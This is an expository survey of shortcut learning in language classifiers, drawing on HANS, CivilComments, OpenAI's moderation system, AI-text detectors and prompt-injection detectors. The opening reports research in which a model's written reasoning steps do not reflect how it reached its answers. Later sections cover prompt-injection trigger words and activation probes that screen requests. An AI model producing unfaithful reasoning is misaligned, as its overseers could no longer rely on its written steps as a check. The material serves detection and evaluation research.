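*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subject areas and perform worse when the usual pairing changes. It calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because nobody could confirm that those models had trained on the dataset containing the correlation. It did not examine reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

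A model can learn shortcuts even when it is trained to write an intermediate step before its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) tested this on artificial arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c, with results that wrap around at 38 as hours do on a clock. The model learned to write the difference a − b first and then the answer. If *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the difference is. If *c* is 19, the answer is 0 for every even difference. Throughout training, the model was more likely to bypass the intermediate step when *c* was 0, 2 or 19 than on ordinary problems.

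Unlike the word "honestly" in a review, this shortcut also works outside the training data, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. But it undermines the use of the written steps as a check, because a model can write down a sensible intermediate result and still take its answer from another feature of the problem. The experiment used a small artificial task, so it cannot show how often large reasoning models do this when they classify ordinary text.

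## Tests in which the usual correlation no longer holds

To find out what a model learned from an ordinary corpus, researchers change the test instead of the training data. They pick a feature that usually goes with one label, write or collect examples in which it goes with another, and count the errors. A model that relies on the feature should misclassify these examples even if it does well on ordinary held-out text. Planting a shortcut, by contrast, requires control of the training data and shows only what a model can learn.

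### Shared words without shared meaning

"The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used pairs like this to build HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test for natural language inference models. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI (MNLI) followed rules of thumb that usually work in that corpus.

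| Rule: the first sentence implies ... | Pair on which the rule fails | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

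The rules are nested, so the counts in the first row include those in the other two. The first rule gives the right answer in 89% of the MNLI examples where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by adding a second shortcut about negation, without giving up the first rule.

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each rule, five on which it works and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" without using the first sentence. Half of the 30,000 pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

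Four models trained on MNLI came close to labelling every pair as entailment. One ignored word order, one processed the words in sequence, one used a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and the fourth was BERT. They were almost always right on the entailed pairs, but their accuracy on the others was mostly below 10%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, but 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

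Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the pairs, so difficulty alone does not explain the models' failure. Crowd workers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that other researchers had measured on MNLI, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair, whereas the models failed on only one. BERT also had the necessary grammar, since the same pretrained model had done well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. Most of the models also did very well on HANS after training on MNLI plus 30,000 extra pairs built like those in the test. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute much of the failure to MNLI, which did too little to train the models to use the grammar they could represent.

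### One hundred runs of the same training

A single trained model can perform unusually well or badly by chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The last three rows of the table show HANS pairs in which the first sentence does not imply the second.

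| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

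These differences could hardly have shown up in scores on the held-out MNLI pairs. If exceptions to the word-overlap rule are as rare there as in the training data, only six or seven of the 9,815 pairs contradict it. Getting all of them wrong would lower a model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the scores of the 100 runs spanned 1.2 points.

The second and third rows are a clear case of underspecification. Every run in them started from the same pretrained weights. D'Amour and colleagues later found similar variation when they also changed BERT's pretraining. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many low-loss solutions that it favors equally, so small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that supports this, in which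 the models that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low loss. The runs had apparently reached different solutions, rather than stronger and weaker versions of the same one.

By contrast, all 100 runs failed on the passive sentences in the last row. The cause must be something the runs shared, such as the training data or the pretrained model, so choosing a different run would not help. A developer who trains only once cannot tell this kind of failure from one caused by an unlucky seed.

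A slightly higher held-out score also doesn't show that one training run is better than another. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned the base version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the models' true error rates was only 0.21 points. Most of the apparent difference between runs came from which examples were in the test set. The larger version of BERT was less stable, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points in true error.

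Real distribution shifts don't always separate the runs as sharply as HANS does. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) compared the variation between runs on familiar and unfamiliar data in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with shifts taken from practice. Excluding two datasets with small test groups, the standard deviation averaged 2.0 points in distribution and 2.6 out of distribution. They suggest that the difference may be small because their datasets include several training sources and a validation set from outside the training distribution. HANS, by contrast, consists entirely of cases whose classification the MNLI training data barely constrains.

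### Small edits and matched sentences

Nobody would write most of the sentences in HANS, so it can show only a limited amount about ordinary text. Contrast sets, which Gardner, Artzi and colleagues proposed in 2020, start from existing test examples instead. Someone who knows the task edits each example slightly so that the right answer changes. For instance, the MNLI pair "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him" is labeled entailment. Adding the word "her" to the first sentence gives "Finally she turned her back to him", which contradicts the second.

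A model that judges by word overlap will probably give both versions the same answer and get one of them right. Over many such pairs it would score 50%, which could be mistaken for partial understanding, but it would score zero if it got credit only when both answers were right. Such edits caused the large drop in accuracy reported earlier for a conventional classifier.

HateCheck applies the same idea to whole groups of sentences. Röttger and colleagues organised it into 29 checks based on earlier research and interviews with people from civil society groups. Each check covers one kind of expression, such as a slur or a quotation of hate speech by someone who condemns it. A classifier that has learned to flag "all immigrants", for example, will correctly flag "D3ath to all immigrants" but wrongly flag a warning that such threats lead to jail.

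All the texts in a check have the same correct label, so its score means little on its own. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) illustrates this with "I hate women", which is hateful, and "I hate pizza", which is not. A classifier that flags every sentence containing "hate" would score 100% on a check made of sentences like the first and 0% on one made of sentences like the second. Comparing the two scores reveals the rule the classifier follows, whereas average accuracy would only show that it makes mistakes.

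*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages. It left out reclaimed slurs and slurs with an innocent second meaning, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, and adapted the misspelling checks to Arabic and Mandarin script. A shortcut that depends on English spelling may have no counterpart in another language, so a result in English can't be assumed to hold in the others.

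### Worst-group accuracy on real comments

CivilComments consists of comments posted under online articles through a platform that closed in 2017. Annotators rated each comment for toxicity and noted which identities it mentioned. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), 8.0% of all comments count as toxic, compared with 15.1% of those that mention men and 22.6% of those that mention heterosexual people. Mentioning an identity therefore predicts the toxic label, although it is not toxic in itself.

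Koh and colleagues used about 450,000 of these comments to test whether classifiers rely on this correlation. They took eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) and divided the comments mentioning each into toxic and harmless ones, which gives 16 groups. The groups overlap, because a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group. A classifier's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst:

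worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of P(f(x) = y | x in *g*)

Measuring accuracy separately for each label matters because opposite errors can produce the same overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 comments that mention Muslims and 1,000 others that mention Christians, with 200 toxic comments in each set. If its only errors are flagging 100 harmless comments in the first set and missing 100 toxic ones in the second, it is 90% accurate on both. But it misclassifies one in eight of the harmless comments that mention Muslims and half of the toxic comments that mention Christians.

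Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) reported similar results for BERT itself with standard training, at 92.6% on average and 59.0% on the worst group. BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, so its highest error rate came from missing abuse rather than flagging harmless remarks about a minority.

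Part of the reason is that toxic comments are rare, so a classifier can keep its average error low by leaning towards "harmless". When Koh and colleagues gave both labels equal weight in training, DistilBERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%. Much of the original gap had come from the imbalance between the labels, rather than from the identities. The differences that remained after a similar balancing method show the influence of identity more clearly:

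| Identity mentioned | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The classifier more readily flagged comments that mention Black or White people, so it caught more of the toxic ones but also wrongly flagged over a quarter of the harmless ones. It flagged comments that mention Christians less readily and so missed more of the toxic ones. Reliance on identity words would produce this pattern, but the table doesn't prove it, because comments about some groups may be harder to classify. For example, annotators may disagree more about comments on race.

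One way to check whether a distribution shift causes a model's low accuracy on a group is to train a model on that group alone and see whether it does better there. Koh and colleagues did this with records of police stops in New York, where accuracy differed greatly between racial groups. The differences did not shrink, which suggested that they came from noisy data rather than a distribution shift. They could not repeat the check on CivilComments because comments mentioning Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train an accurate model.

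The labels are also open to dispute. A comment is labeled toxic only if a majority of its annotators rated it toxic. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which uses CivilComments to test a method for finding unreported cases, found comments labeled "harmless" that a large minority of annotators had rated toxic. A classifier that flags such a comment is scored as wrong, though many readers would agree with it.

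### Why better pretraining fixes one shortcut and leaves another

Ravuru and Srivastava also trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, and tested both models on HANS. The figures are averages over three runs of standard training.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, all pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| HANS, not entailed: same words, different order | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| HANS, not entailed: unbroken run of words | 1.4% | 30.2% |
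| HANS, not entailed: grammatical unit | 5.3% | 40.7% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 59.0% | 55.7% |

RoBERTa's improvement on HANS is less complete than its overall score of 74.5% suggests. Both models were nearly perfect on the entailed half of the test, so that score means RoBERTa got only about half of the other pairs right. It was mostly right when reordering the words changed the meaning, but it still usually classified "The doctor near the actor danced" as entailing "The actor danced".

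Pretraining helps here because grammar is a better guide to the labels than word overlap. A model that has learned a lot of grammar from general text can use it to label both the pairs that follow the overlap rule and the 261 that break it. Warstadt and colleagues found that a heavily pretrained model may need only a few such exceptions to switch to the grammatical rule.

In CivilComments, even a model that interprets every sentence correctly could lower its average error by taking identity into account. Suppose a comment's wording is five times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. If 8.0% of comments are toxic, the probability that this one is toxic is about 30%, and the classifier doesn't flag it. If the comment also mentions heterosexual people, the base rate of toxicity is 22.6%, so the same wording gives a probability of 59%, and the classifier flags it. Both estimates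 are right for this data, assuming the wording is equally informative in both cases, but harmless comments about heterosexual people will be flagged more often. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this is a structural failure rather than a result of underspecification.

Better pretraining can leave fewer comments ambiguous to the model, but it doesn't stop the model from using the starting rates. General text may also contain the same association between identities and abuse. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining may go with heavier reliance on a demographic shortcut, since RoBERTa did 3.3 points worse than BERT on the worst group. The evidence is thin because the comparison rests on three runs per model, and a model that flagged fewer comments of every kind could also lose accuracy on a toxic group.

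BERT and RoBERTa are also small by current standards. Ravuru and Srivastava chose them to check a new method because earlier work had established which spurious features each one uses. Their 2026 scores for these older models don't show that a current large model, given instructions instead of fine-tuning, would make the same errors. The tests can easily be run on other models because they require only a model's answers, not its weights. Röttger and colleagues, for example, used HateCheck to find serious weaknesses in two commercial systems.

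### Problems with purpose-built tests

Published tests can end up in training data. OpenAI used HateCheck's texts to train its moderation system, so that system's score on them would no longer be a fair measure. HANS has been on a public website since 2019 and could have been included in text collected to train language models. A recent model could therefore score high because it was trained on the test, so new sentences of the same kind would be a safer check.

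Training on such examples can also teach a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data but left out the passive sentences that entail their partner, BERT scored 0% on those. The training data still contained many passive sentences with the opposite label, and BERT had probably learned that a passive sentence never entails its partner. Some of the benefit carried over to a test with comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", where accuracy rose dramatically on short sentences and modestly on long ones. The extra training had therefore taught BERT something general about word order as well as some facts about the templates.

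Contrast sets may have artifacts of their own, since people write them. If editors usually reverse a label by inserting "not", a model with a rule about "not" can get the edited examples right for the wrong reason. Some HANS labels are also debatable. Given "The actor was helped by the judge", the actor may also have helped the judge, so McCoy and colleagues merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label to avoid choosing between them. Other pairs are difficult even for people. Many readers of "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" will at first think the actors presented the doctors.

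A more basic limitation is that each test covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of, so a classifier that passes may still rely on others. The 16 groups in CivilComments all concern identity, but Ravuru and Srivastava's automated search of the same data also found that frequent use of "you" predicted toxicity. A classifier could treat every identity alike and still flag harmless comments because they use "you" often.

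The CivilComments test also keeps much constant. Koh and colleagues put different articles in the training and test sets, but all the comments came from one platform, and the split was random, so both sets cover the same period. They point out that online discussion changes quickly, and that something people consider toxic today may not have appeared in data from a few months ago.

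## What happened to classifiers on real traffic and new sources

In ordinary use, unlike in the CivilComments test, a classifier receives texts from other websites, other writers and later dates, and several kinds of shift can happen at once. Studies of these shifts give good evidence that classifiers fail, but because so much changes together, they rarely show which feature caused the failure.

### OpenAI's moderation system in 2022

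OpenAI's moderation system is one of the few commercial classifiers whose developers have described such failures in detail. It had to adapt from short public posts to the long prompts in the company's own traffic. Markov and colleagues used a method called input reduction to see which words it relied on. They took training texts that the classifier scored highly and repeatedly deleted the token whose removal lowered the score least, until the score fell below 0.8. The text left just before that point is enough to trigger the classifier by itself. On average, the texts shrank from 722 characters to 16.

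A reduction to 2% of the text doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut, because a single threat in a long prompt can justify the label. To check whether the remaining words were the threat, the researchers compared them with the verdicts of outside moderation services and with keyword lists, and inferred that about 97% of the remainders were unsafe. They read the other 3% themselves and found that punctuation, such as a full stop, had contributed to some of the scores. Other remainders were long and close to the original text, a possible sign that the model had memorised it.

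The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Other moderation services may have learned the same shortcuts from similar public data, so their agreement doesn't show that a word's score is right. A word can also be unsafe in most texts but harmless in a particular one, like "kill" in a warning that threats lead to jail. The team also ran the method on training texts, so the results could not show how the classifier labeled harmless texts in the traffic.

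Staff found some of the clearest errors, including the high hate scores for the "#" sign, by trying out inputs by hand before a release, a practice known as red-teaming. The model also gave high hate and violence scores to texts with words such as "black". It should have flagged "I hate black people!" but not "I hate black cats!". Earlier versions had classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The explanations for these errors are more tentative. Markov and colleagues attribute the "#" error to short hateful tweets, but they report no experiment that removed only those tweets.

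To weaken the association with identity, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which became hateful examples when filled with a group of people and harmless ones when filled with an object such as "black blanket". The researchers believe this contrast teaches the model that neither a negative adjective nor a mention of a group is hateful by itself. The templates they describe teach only the point about adjectives, because a model can separate the hateful examples from the harmless ones perfectly by whether they mention a group. It would have to learn from other training examples that a bare mention such as "black women." is harmless.

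### What each kind of data added

The team then compared three training sets by testing the resulting classifiers on texts from its own traffic. The first had about 90,000 public examples, some from academic datasets and some from web pages that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. The second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third added another 60,000 labelled texts from production.

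The measure was average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The curve comes from ranking the test texts by score and lowering the threshold for flagging them step by step. At each step, precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's texts that are flagged. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the category's share of the test set, which is close to zero for rare categories. The "adversarial" columns below refer to a training method explained later.

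| Training data | Hate: standard | Hate: adversarial | Self-harm: standard | Self-harm: adversarial | Graphic violence: standard | Graphic violence: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.165 | 0.453 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.093 | 0.507 |
| Public, synthetic and production | 0.843 | 0.818 | 0.621 | 0.632 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

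With standard training, the synthetic examples raised the score for hate by 0.134, and the slightly smaller batch of production texts raised it by another 0.292. For graphic violence, the synthetic examples lowered the score. In other tests, performance also fell when the researchers generated twice as much text as they had labelled data and took each label from the prompt instead of from an annotator.

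The jump to 0.843 may not be due only to the removal of shortcuts. Unlike the public texts, the production texts had the right length and topics, and annotators had labelled them by OpenAI's own rules. Labelling rules alone can affect scores. Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. On a public test set with OpenAI's labels, OpenAI's model had the higher average precision for hate, 0.797 against 0.691. On comments that Jigsaw had labelled as toxic or not, Perspective led by 0.977 to 0.930, although the two systems' categories matched only approximately.

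### Active learning: choosing which texts to label

Finding undesired texts in production traffic by labelling at random is expensive because they are so rare. Hateful texts made up 0.17% of OpenAI's traffic, so labelling 2,000 random texts would find three or four. Active learning uses the current model to choose more informative texts to label. OpenAI scored a large random sample of its traffic and sent annotators a mixture of texts chosen at random, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. The team could then retrain the model on the new labels and repeat the process.

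The researchers started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds of active learning. In each round, they scored 500,000 production texts and selected about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the selected texts had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of a random sample, and 3.09% of the selected texts were hateful. Active learning improved average precision more than random selection did in every category.

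Active learning can also correct shortcuts, though the experiment did not measure this. If a model flags any text with "#", the high-scoring texts will include many harmless posts with hashtags. Annotators will mark these as safe, which gives the next model counterexamples to learn from. Active learning helps less with hateful texts that the model scores near zero, because only the random part of the sample can find them. If half of all hateful texts scored near zero, they would make up 0.085% of the traffic, and annotators would have to label nearly 12,000 random texts to find ten of them.

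The selection also shifts the distribution. If it changed only the proportion of hateful texts, from 0.17% to 3.09%, it would multiply the odds of hate by almost 19. A text with a true probability of 5% would then get a score of about 50%. The random part of the sample is therefore needed for setting thresholds as well as for finding what the model misses, and it can also be used to monitor for drift.

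### Domain-adversarial training: using texts without labels

At the start of the project, OpenAI had labelled public texts and a great deal of unlabelled traffic. Domain-adversarial training tries to use both. One part of the network turns a text into a representation, and a second part predicts the label from it. A third part, the critic, gives each representation a number and learns to make the average number for public texts as different as possible from the average for production texts. The first part learns to make that difference small. If *D* is the difference that the best critic can achieve, training minimises

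classification loss + λ × D

where OpenAI set λ to 0.01. The critic needs to know only where a text came from, so the production texts need no labels. If the representation records that a text looks like a tweet, the critic can use this to tell the sources apart, which gives the network a reason to discard the information. The classifier then can't use it as a sign of hate.

The researchers gave the method 100,000 unlabelled production texts and averaged the results over three training runs. When all the labelled data was public, the method raised average precision for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the team added labelled production texts, the gain was only 0.011. One would expect this, since unlabelled texts show what the traffic looks like but not which of it is harmful. That helps a model with no other information about the traffic, but a model with 60,000 labelled examples can learn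 directly which features work there.

For hate, the method raised the score only with the public data and lowered it with the other two training sets. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model could not find a representation that worked very well for both sources. The different label proportions create another conflict. If, say, 20% of the public texts are hateful and 0.17% of the production texts are, a representation that perfectly separates hate from harmless text will have a different distribution in each source. The critic can detect that difference too, so training the model to remove it pushes the model to lose some of the genuine signal.

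None of these measures removed the identity bias completely. The researchers warned that the finished model might still give higher hate scores to texts with the word "gay" and higher sexual-content scores to texts with the word "her".

### From Wikipedia to news comments

OpenAI's traffic is private, so outsiders cannot repeat its comparison. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied a similar change of source with public data in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained BERT on comments written on Wikipedia's discussion pages between 2004 and 2015, then tested it on other comments from the same set and on a million CivilComments posts, written on about 50 news sites between 2015 and 2017.

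| | Wikipedia | News sites |
|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic comments | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of BERT | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of calling every comment harmless | 90.4% | 97.5% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.973 | 0.780 |
| Average precision | 0.802 | 0.669 |

(The toxic share for the news sites is lower than the 8.0% given earlier for the same collection, probably because the researchers used a stricter cut-off.)

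The classifier's accuracy was higher on the news comments, but it still did worse there than a program that passes everything. The area under the ROC curve is a better measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it fell from 97% to 78%. Label shift alone can't explain the fall, because making toxic comments rarer would not change this probability if the comments themselves stayed the same. The fall also wasn't limited to one model, since the study tried five ways of estimating uncertainty with two loss functions, and all ten combinations scored between 77% and 80% on the news comments.

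Kivlichan and colleagues point to differences in topic and time period, and to unusual language such as newly coined words. They also warn that models may rely on surface features such as dialect. The experiment did not vary any of these separately, and the two collections also came from separate labelling projects, so the cause of the 19-point drop is not established.

The study's main question was which comments to send to human moderators. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of toxicity, so it is highest when *p* is 0.5. Sending the most uncertain comments worked better than sending those with the highest toxicity scores, but it helps only with errors in uncertain predictions. The average precision of using uncertainty to find errors fell from 0.405 on Wikipedia to 0.358 on the news sites. These figures are hard to compare because the random baseline for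 average precision is the error rate, which also fell, from 7.7% to 3.7%.

### Human writers mistaken for machines

Programs that detect AI-written text have to handle text from a particularly wide range of sources, and a false alarm can mean an accusation of cheating. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL English test, taken from a Chinese educational forum, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People wrote all of the essays, but on average the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

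The researchers suspected perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ))

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Language models tend to produce predictable text, so many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of a machine. People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, which also lowers perplexity. Low perplexity may therefore separate machines from fluent writers and still be misleading about learners.

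The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the others, but the TOEFL and American essays also differed in topic, setting and the age of the writers. Liang and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT change the essays' word choice. Enriching the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays raised their perplexity and lowered the average false alarm rate to 11.8%. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays lowered their perplexity and raised the rate from 5.2% to 56.7%.

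Few studies of classifiers in use come this close to isolating a feature. The edited essays were no longer purely human because ChatGPT had rewritten them, which might explain part of the rise for the American essays. It can't explain why ChatGPT's edits made the TOEFL essays look less artificial. But the edits may have changed more than vocabulary, and the samples were small. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, an early language model, so the exact rates are weak evidence about detectors sold today.

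A more recent study, *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), still found large numbers of false alarms. The researchers fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa classifier on each of four collections of human and machine text. IntelLabs contains reviews of scientific papers, FAID contains student theses and paper abstracts, and MAGE and MIRAGE each mix several kinds of text. On held-out texts from the collection they were trained on, these plain classifiers mostly matched or beat detectors designed specially for the task. The table shows the share of machine texts each classifier caught in the other collections, using a threshold that flagged 1% of the human texts.

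| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

Guessing would catch 1%, so some of these detectors were close to useless outside their own collection. The collections differed in subject matter, in the language models that wrote the machine texts, and in how people compiled the data. To narrow down the cause, the researchers trained on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested on the tenth, keeping the set of language models the same. The classifier caught an average of 58.8% of machine texts, compared with 80.1% when it had trained on every domain.

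Even that figure overstates the detector's performance, because choosing a threshold that flags exactly 1% of human texts requires labelled human texts from the new domain. Without them, a user would have to rely on the raw scores, and the classifier gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts from unseen domains (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. It scored 99.4% of all 10,000 human and machine texts within 0.05 of zero or one, and 69% of these confident classifications were correct. Nearly all of the roughly 3,100 confident errors were human texts labelled as machine-written.

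The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.934 in this test, but it does not reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. A human text at 0.96 and a machine text at 0.999 are in the right order, yet any ordinary threshold flags both as machine-written. The result resembles the experiment with invented surnames, in which models were confidently wrong about unfamiliar people, although here nobody planted the correlation. Shen and colleagues do not identify the features that made human texts look artificial, but the test does narrow the cause to something that varies with the domain.

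The classifier trained on MAGE did better on one new source than on MAGE itself. It caught an average of 89.6% of machine texts in HC3, an early collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, at the same 1% rate of false alarms. ChatGPT's early answers may have been easy to recognise, or MAGE may have been varied enough to cover most of what HC3 contains.

Training on several collections together improved performance on an unseen collection, but left it far below the usual level. Training on text from the target source helped more, as it had at OpenAI. In FAID's test, which involved sorting texts into human-written, machine-written and mixed, RoBERTa correctly classified 72.7% of essays for the IELTS English test after training on theses and abstracts. Further training on a separate set of IELTS essays raised this to 91.5%.

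### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

Companies that build products on language models often screen incoming text for prompt injection, which is text meant to replace the model's instructions. Many of these attacks contain the word "ignore", but so does a programmer's question, "Can I ignore this warning?" In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test called NotInject from harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks.

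To find the words, the researchers took a set of attacks and a set of ordinary requests, ranked the words in each by frequency, and looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security experience then removed irrelevant candidates. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 sentences, 113 containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three. The researchers checked that every sentence was harmless. The table compares false alarms on these sentences with those on ordinary harmless text.

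| Detector | Ordinary harmless text | Harmless sentences with trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o, given instructions | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% |

The clearest case is ProtectAIv2, which passed most ordinary text but flagged over two fifths of the sentences with trigger words. PromptGuard flagged 99.1% of those sentences, but this is weaker evidence that the words were responsible, because it also flagged nearly three quarters of ordinary harmless text. Even for ProtectAIv2, the comparison isn't controlled, because the ordinary texts came from other collections and differ from GPT-4o-mini's sentences in more than their trigger words. Li and Liu also show that the model gave "ignore" a very high attention weight in one misclassified question. That fits their explanation, but an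 attention weight doesn't measure how the classification would change without the word.

The researchers also trained their own detector on about 77,000 texts. When they added 435 generated examples, most or all of them attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets, its false alarm rate on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. They then ran the trained model on each token in its vocabulary separately. No single token is an attack, so the model must have learned to treat any token it flagged as a warning sign by itself. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using the flagged tokens and retrained the detector from scratch with these texts included, which lowered the false alarm rate to 12.7%.

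Changing little more than 1% of the training data removed most of the false alarms, which is good evidence that the data caused them. It is less certain that the classifier learned to interpret the words in context. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the repair texts and the test sentences from similar instructions, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the style of GPT-4o-mini's harmless texts. Testing the classifier on sentences written by people would settle this.

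*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) used NotInject to test newer safety classifiers, which look for harmful requests in general rather than prompt injection. One of them, Granite Guardian, wrongly flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word (1.8%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.6%). Both rates are much lower than ProtectAIv2's. Because the counts are small, the increase is clearer than its exact size.

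They also fed several classifiers a request one token at a time and tracked the predicted probability of harm. The predictions depended largely on the phrase "credit card details", although the request came from a collection of safe requests that look unsafe. Lek and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a model for predicting a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", and not for accounting for the rest of the text. Their own classifier, which scores how well each label explains the whole text, produced fewer such false alarms. But it also used a different type of language model from the other classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show that the objective caused the improvement.

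### Short prompts, security questions and very long inputs

Activation probes screen requests with less compute by reading the internal activity of the language model that is answering them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the numbers the model has computed for each token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They report separate false alarm rates for several kinds of harmless prompt.

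Even the ordinary prompts involved a mild distribution shift. The harmless traffic came from one Google product in training and another in testing, and the researchers set the thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding before testing on coding prompts. The second group contained legitimate security questions, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. The third group contained coding requests with whole software repositories attached, averaging over 900,000 tokens. Except in the last row of the table, the researchers had trained the probes only on shorter prompts.

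| How the probe combines the tokens | Ordinary coding prompts | Security questions | Very long coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score, averaged over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| Linear score, highest running average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| Weighted average over all tokens (attention) | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained as above, highest single tokens in use | 1.9% | 17.4% | 44.0% |
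| Highest weighted average in a ten-token window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% |

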